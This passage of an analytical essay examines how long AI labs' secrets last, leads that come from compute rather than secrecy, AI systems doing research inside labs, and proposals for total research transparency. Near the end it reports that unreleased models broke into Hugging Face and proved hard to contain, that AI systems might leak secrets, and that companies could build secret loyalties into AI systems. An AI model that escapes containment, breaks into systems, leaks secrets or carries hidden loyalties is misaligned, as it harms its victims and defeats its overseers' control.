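These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or L for any lab. The model leaves out rivals' own discoveries, although two labs with equally valuable secrets would have no lead over each other. It spreads progress evenly over time, although a single discovery such as the method behind o1 can matter more than a year of small improvements. It omits the time rivals need to train a new model after they learn a method, which lengthens the lead. It also omits the way secrecy shortens the lead by slowing the lab that practices it, because its staff share less with one another and outsiders can't improve its methods. The model also assumes that everyone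 has the same amount of compute.

### Epoch AI's asymmetry test

Equal compute is a poor assumption for most open-weight and Chinese developers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up by using it more efficiently. Its test was whether a source of efficiency helps the follower much more than the leader. If both become three times as efficient, the ratio of their effective compute stays the same:

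(10 × 3) / (1 × 3) = 10

If only the follower does, the ratio falls to about 3.3.

The followers could try to invent better methods than the leaders. Having less compute encourages them to use it efficiently, and they can take risks that would be too expensive in a much larger training run. DeepSeek has produced several innovations in this way, including GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1. But richer labs can run more experiments and pay researchers more. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the laws that predict how these models improve with size, and reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore expects the richer labs to innovate at least as fast.

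Followers can also copy the leaders, but the leaders copy them too, especially when the followers publish. Epoch AI doubts that followers gain enough extra from copying to offset a tenfold gap in compute. Training on a leader's outputs does favor followers, but it probably makes up only part of the gap. Epoch AI concluded that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully compete at the frontier, but its evidence was too limited to rule out that they could.

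Copying can greatly narrow the gap even if it never closes it. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and p = 3. The follower's disadvantage in effective compute would be 90-fold if the leader's private discoveries took two years to reach it, but tenfold if it could copy them immediately. The tenfold gap would remain because copying eliminates the leader's advantage in methods but not in compute.

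### Leads that come from compute

An observer who sees a secretive lab more than a year ahead could easily credit secrecy for a lead that comes mainly from compute. If a leader has ten times the compute and rivals learn its discoveries after six months, its total advantage is about 17-fold, or 13.8 months of lead when g is 12. Compute accounts for 11.1 of those months and secrecy for 2.7.

Open-weight models have mostly trailed by two to six months on public tests, much less than this calculation suggests. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 a little over four months after o1-preview, although Epoch AI estimates that R1 used about a tenth as much training compute as o1 (Epoch's figure for o1 is a guess). Followers have evidently been more efficient than the calculation assumes, perhaps because they trained on the leaders' outputs, unless the public tests overstate the followers' abilities.

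Compute can also change the order of the leaders. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If two labs started level and their training compute grew at these rates, the faster one would have 1.8 times as much after two years. At g = 12, that would give it a lead of 2.8 months, about the same as the lead from secrets that last six months. Anthropic went from trailing GPT-4 by a year to leading several rankings in this period. It kept its methods secret throughout, but its compute spending also grew, so its rise is poor evidence of what secrecy contributed.

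A lab with more compute also gets more out of published methods. Forethought cites a projection by Gundlach and colleagues that better methods made training 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold. Two labs could apply the same published method and get very different benefits, and outsiders might mistake the difference for a secret technique.

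The effect of secrecy may become harder to separate from the effect of compute. Epoch AI thinks the gap in compute between American and Chinese labs could grow over the next few years, because American companies are building enormous data centers while export controls limit China's supply of chips. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, said the gap in AI itself may "actually [be] widening". If Chinese labs fall further behind, people will be tempted to blame secrecy for a gap caused by the shortage of chips.

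### AI that does the research and stays inside the lab

Past leads arose when people did most of the research and labs eventually sold their best models. They are weak evidence about a future in which AI systems do much of the research and labs never release them.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on what labs would do with a model that could substantially speed up AI research, half expected labs to keep it internal and a fifth expected a public release. The rest gave mixed answers, for example that it would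 depend on the company.

In 12 interviews, researchers said that releasing such a model would help competitors. In ten, they said that a lab can't use the same chips for customers and for research. One interviewee suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. As a reason to release the model, researchers in ten interviews mentioned the need for revenue and investment. A startup founder thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, because labs have to raise another $20 billion or so every year. The argument that discoveries would spread anyway through staff, spies or parallel research came up in only three interviews.

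These were opinions from a small, non-random group, and 157 other researchers declined or did not take part. The reasons the interviewees gave are more useful than the number on each side.

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that by November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and even whether to train new ones. Their main concern was safety, because the companies were struggling to control the models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

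The article's sources are anonymous, and it doesn't measure how much stronger the unreleased models are. If the report is right, comparisons of public models understate how far ahead these two labs are. Withholding a model deprives rivals of outputs to train on, whether the lab's motive is safety or protecting its lead. The lab can still reveal what the model can do. When an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, every other lab learned that such a result was possible.

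If AI does a lab's research, fewer people might know each secret, which should reduce leaks. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 0.05% chance of passing it on in any month. The chance that nobody passes it on within a year is then 5% if 500 people know it and 89% if 20 do. The AIs doing the research can't take a job at a competitor, and the lab can monitor everything they write. Shlegeris expects that gossip might also dry up if AI began to speed up research dramatically.

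However, rivals may still discover the method themselves. If their combined chance of doing so is 5% each month, the secret has a 3% chance of lasting the year when 500 people know it and a 48% chance when 20 do. The numbers are invented, but they show that once few people at a lab could leak the secret, independent discovery becomes the main threat. Rivals with AI researchers of their own might quickly make the same discoveries.

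Leaks could also become more damaging. Each of the 20 people would know more of the recipe than a typical employee does now. An AI system that has done the research may contain much of the lab's know-how in its weights, so a thief who copied them would get a system that can do research as well as a product. The systems could also leak secrets themselves. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and some have been very hard to contain in internal tests.

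Automation would also increase the value of whatever stays secret. If it tripled the pace of private discovery, a year would bring three years' worth of progress, and p would rise from 3 to 27. Discoveries kept secret for six months would give a 5.2-fold advantage instead of a 1.7-fold one. If compute still quadrupled every year, the lead would grow only from 2.7 to 4.2 months, but the leader would make much more progress in each of those months.

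The labs with the most compute could run the most AI systems as researchers, so compute and secrecy would reinforce each other. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged this advantage perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. This is the best argument for expecting longer leads, but past lags cannot confirm it or rule it out.

### Whether long leads are desirable

Bostrom's main worry about openness was that it would narrow the gaps between competitors just before one of them built superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability), when the leader might most need to pause. With many competitors near the frontier, at least one would probably continue without adequate safeguards, and they would find it harder to all agree to stop.

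Bostrom thought this argument applied mainly to the final stages. Methods published long before then would have spread anyway, so developers could share their work early and stop later. But a developer that keeps the option to stop sharing can't use its openness as a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

The labs have roughly followed this sequence, though competition was a large part of the reason. Whether it gives them time for safety work depends on how long their secrets last. In Bostrom's example, safety work takes an extra six months. A lead of 2.7 months would not cover that, but one of 10.6 months would. Even a lab with a long lead might use the time to extend it instead of making its system safer.

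Secrecy also has a drawback for safety. Bostrom observed that developers can more easily deceive themselves about whether an AI is safe than about how capable it is, because they get more objective feedback about its capabilities. Outside researchers might correct this bias. He considered openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making labs more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox asked Daniel Kokotajlo of the project for the plan's founding principles, and the first two he gave were to buy time and to have "total research transparency".

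In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes a level of transparency at which, roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and designs, and could run any experiment a researcher can run. Model weights and customer data would stay protected, even from the researchers. The United States and China would regulate frontier development together, so that each could take its time without fearing that the other was racing ahead.

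The plan addresses Bostrom's worry with an agreement under which a leader could pause because its rivals had promised to do the same, and everyone could check whether they were pausing. Companies would also have less reason to race for new methods that their competitors would see at once. Bostrom similarly wrote that developers who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety.

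Cotra supports total transparency partly because of her work at METR. For a recent report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance and could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the information. When a wider group of experts saw the findings, they raised many new considerations. Cotra argues that total transparency would let outsiders look for dangers nobody had thought to ask about, and let researchers at competing companies point out violations as they happened. It would also make it much harder for a company to build secret loyalties into an AI system that governments rely on.

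Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects the world to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

The agreement might also be hard to sustain. Forethought notes that the plan would let the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035 while slowing progress in methods. If the best methods become more obvious as compute grows, researchers may find them anyway. A country or company outside the agreement could use everything the others published, although it would still need enough compute to do so.

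The two proposals therefore suit different circumstances. Without an enforceable agreement, total transparency would narrow the gaps between rivals and leave them free to race, as Bostrom feared. An enforceable agreement would reduce a leader's need to gain time through secrecy, though some governments might still value a national lead more than the ability to see what their rivals are doing.
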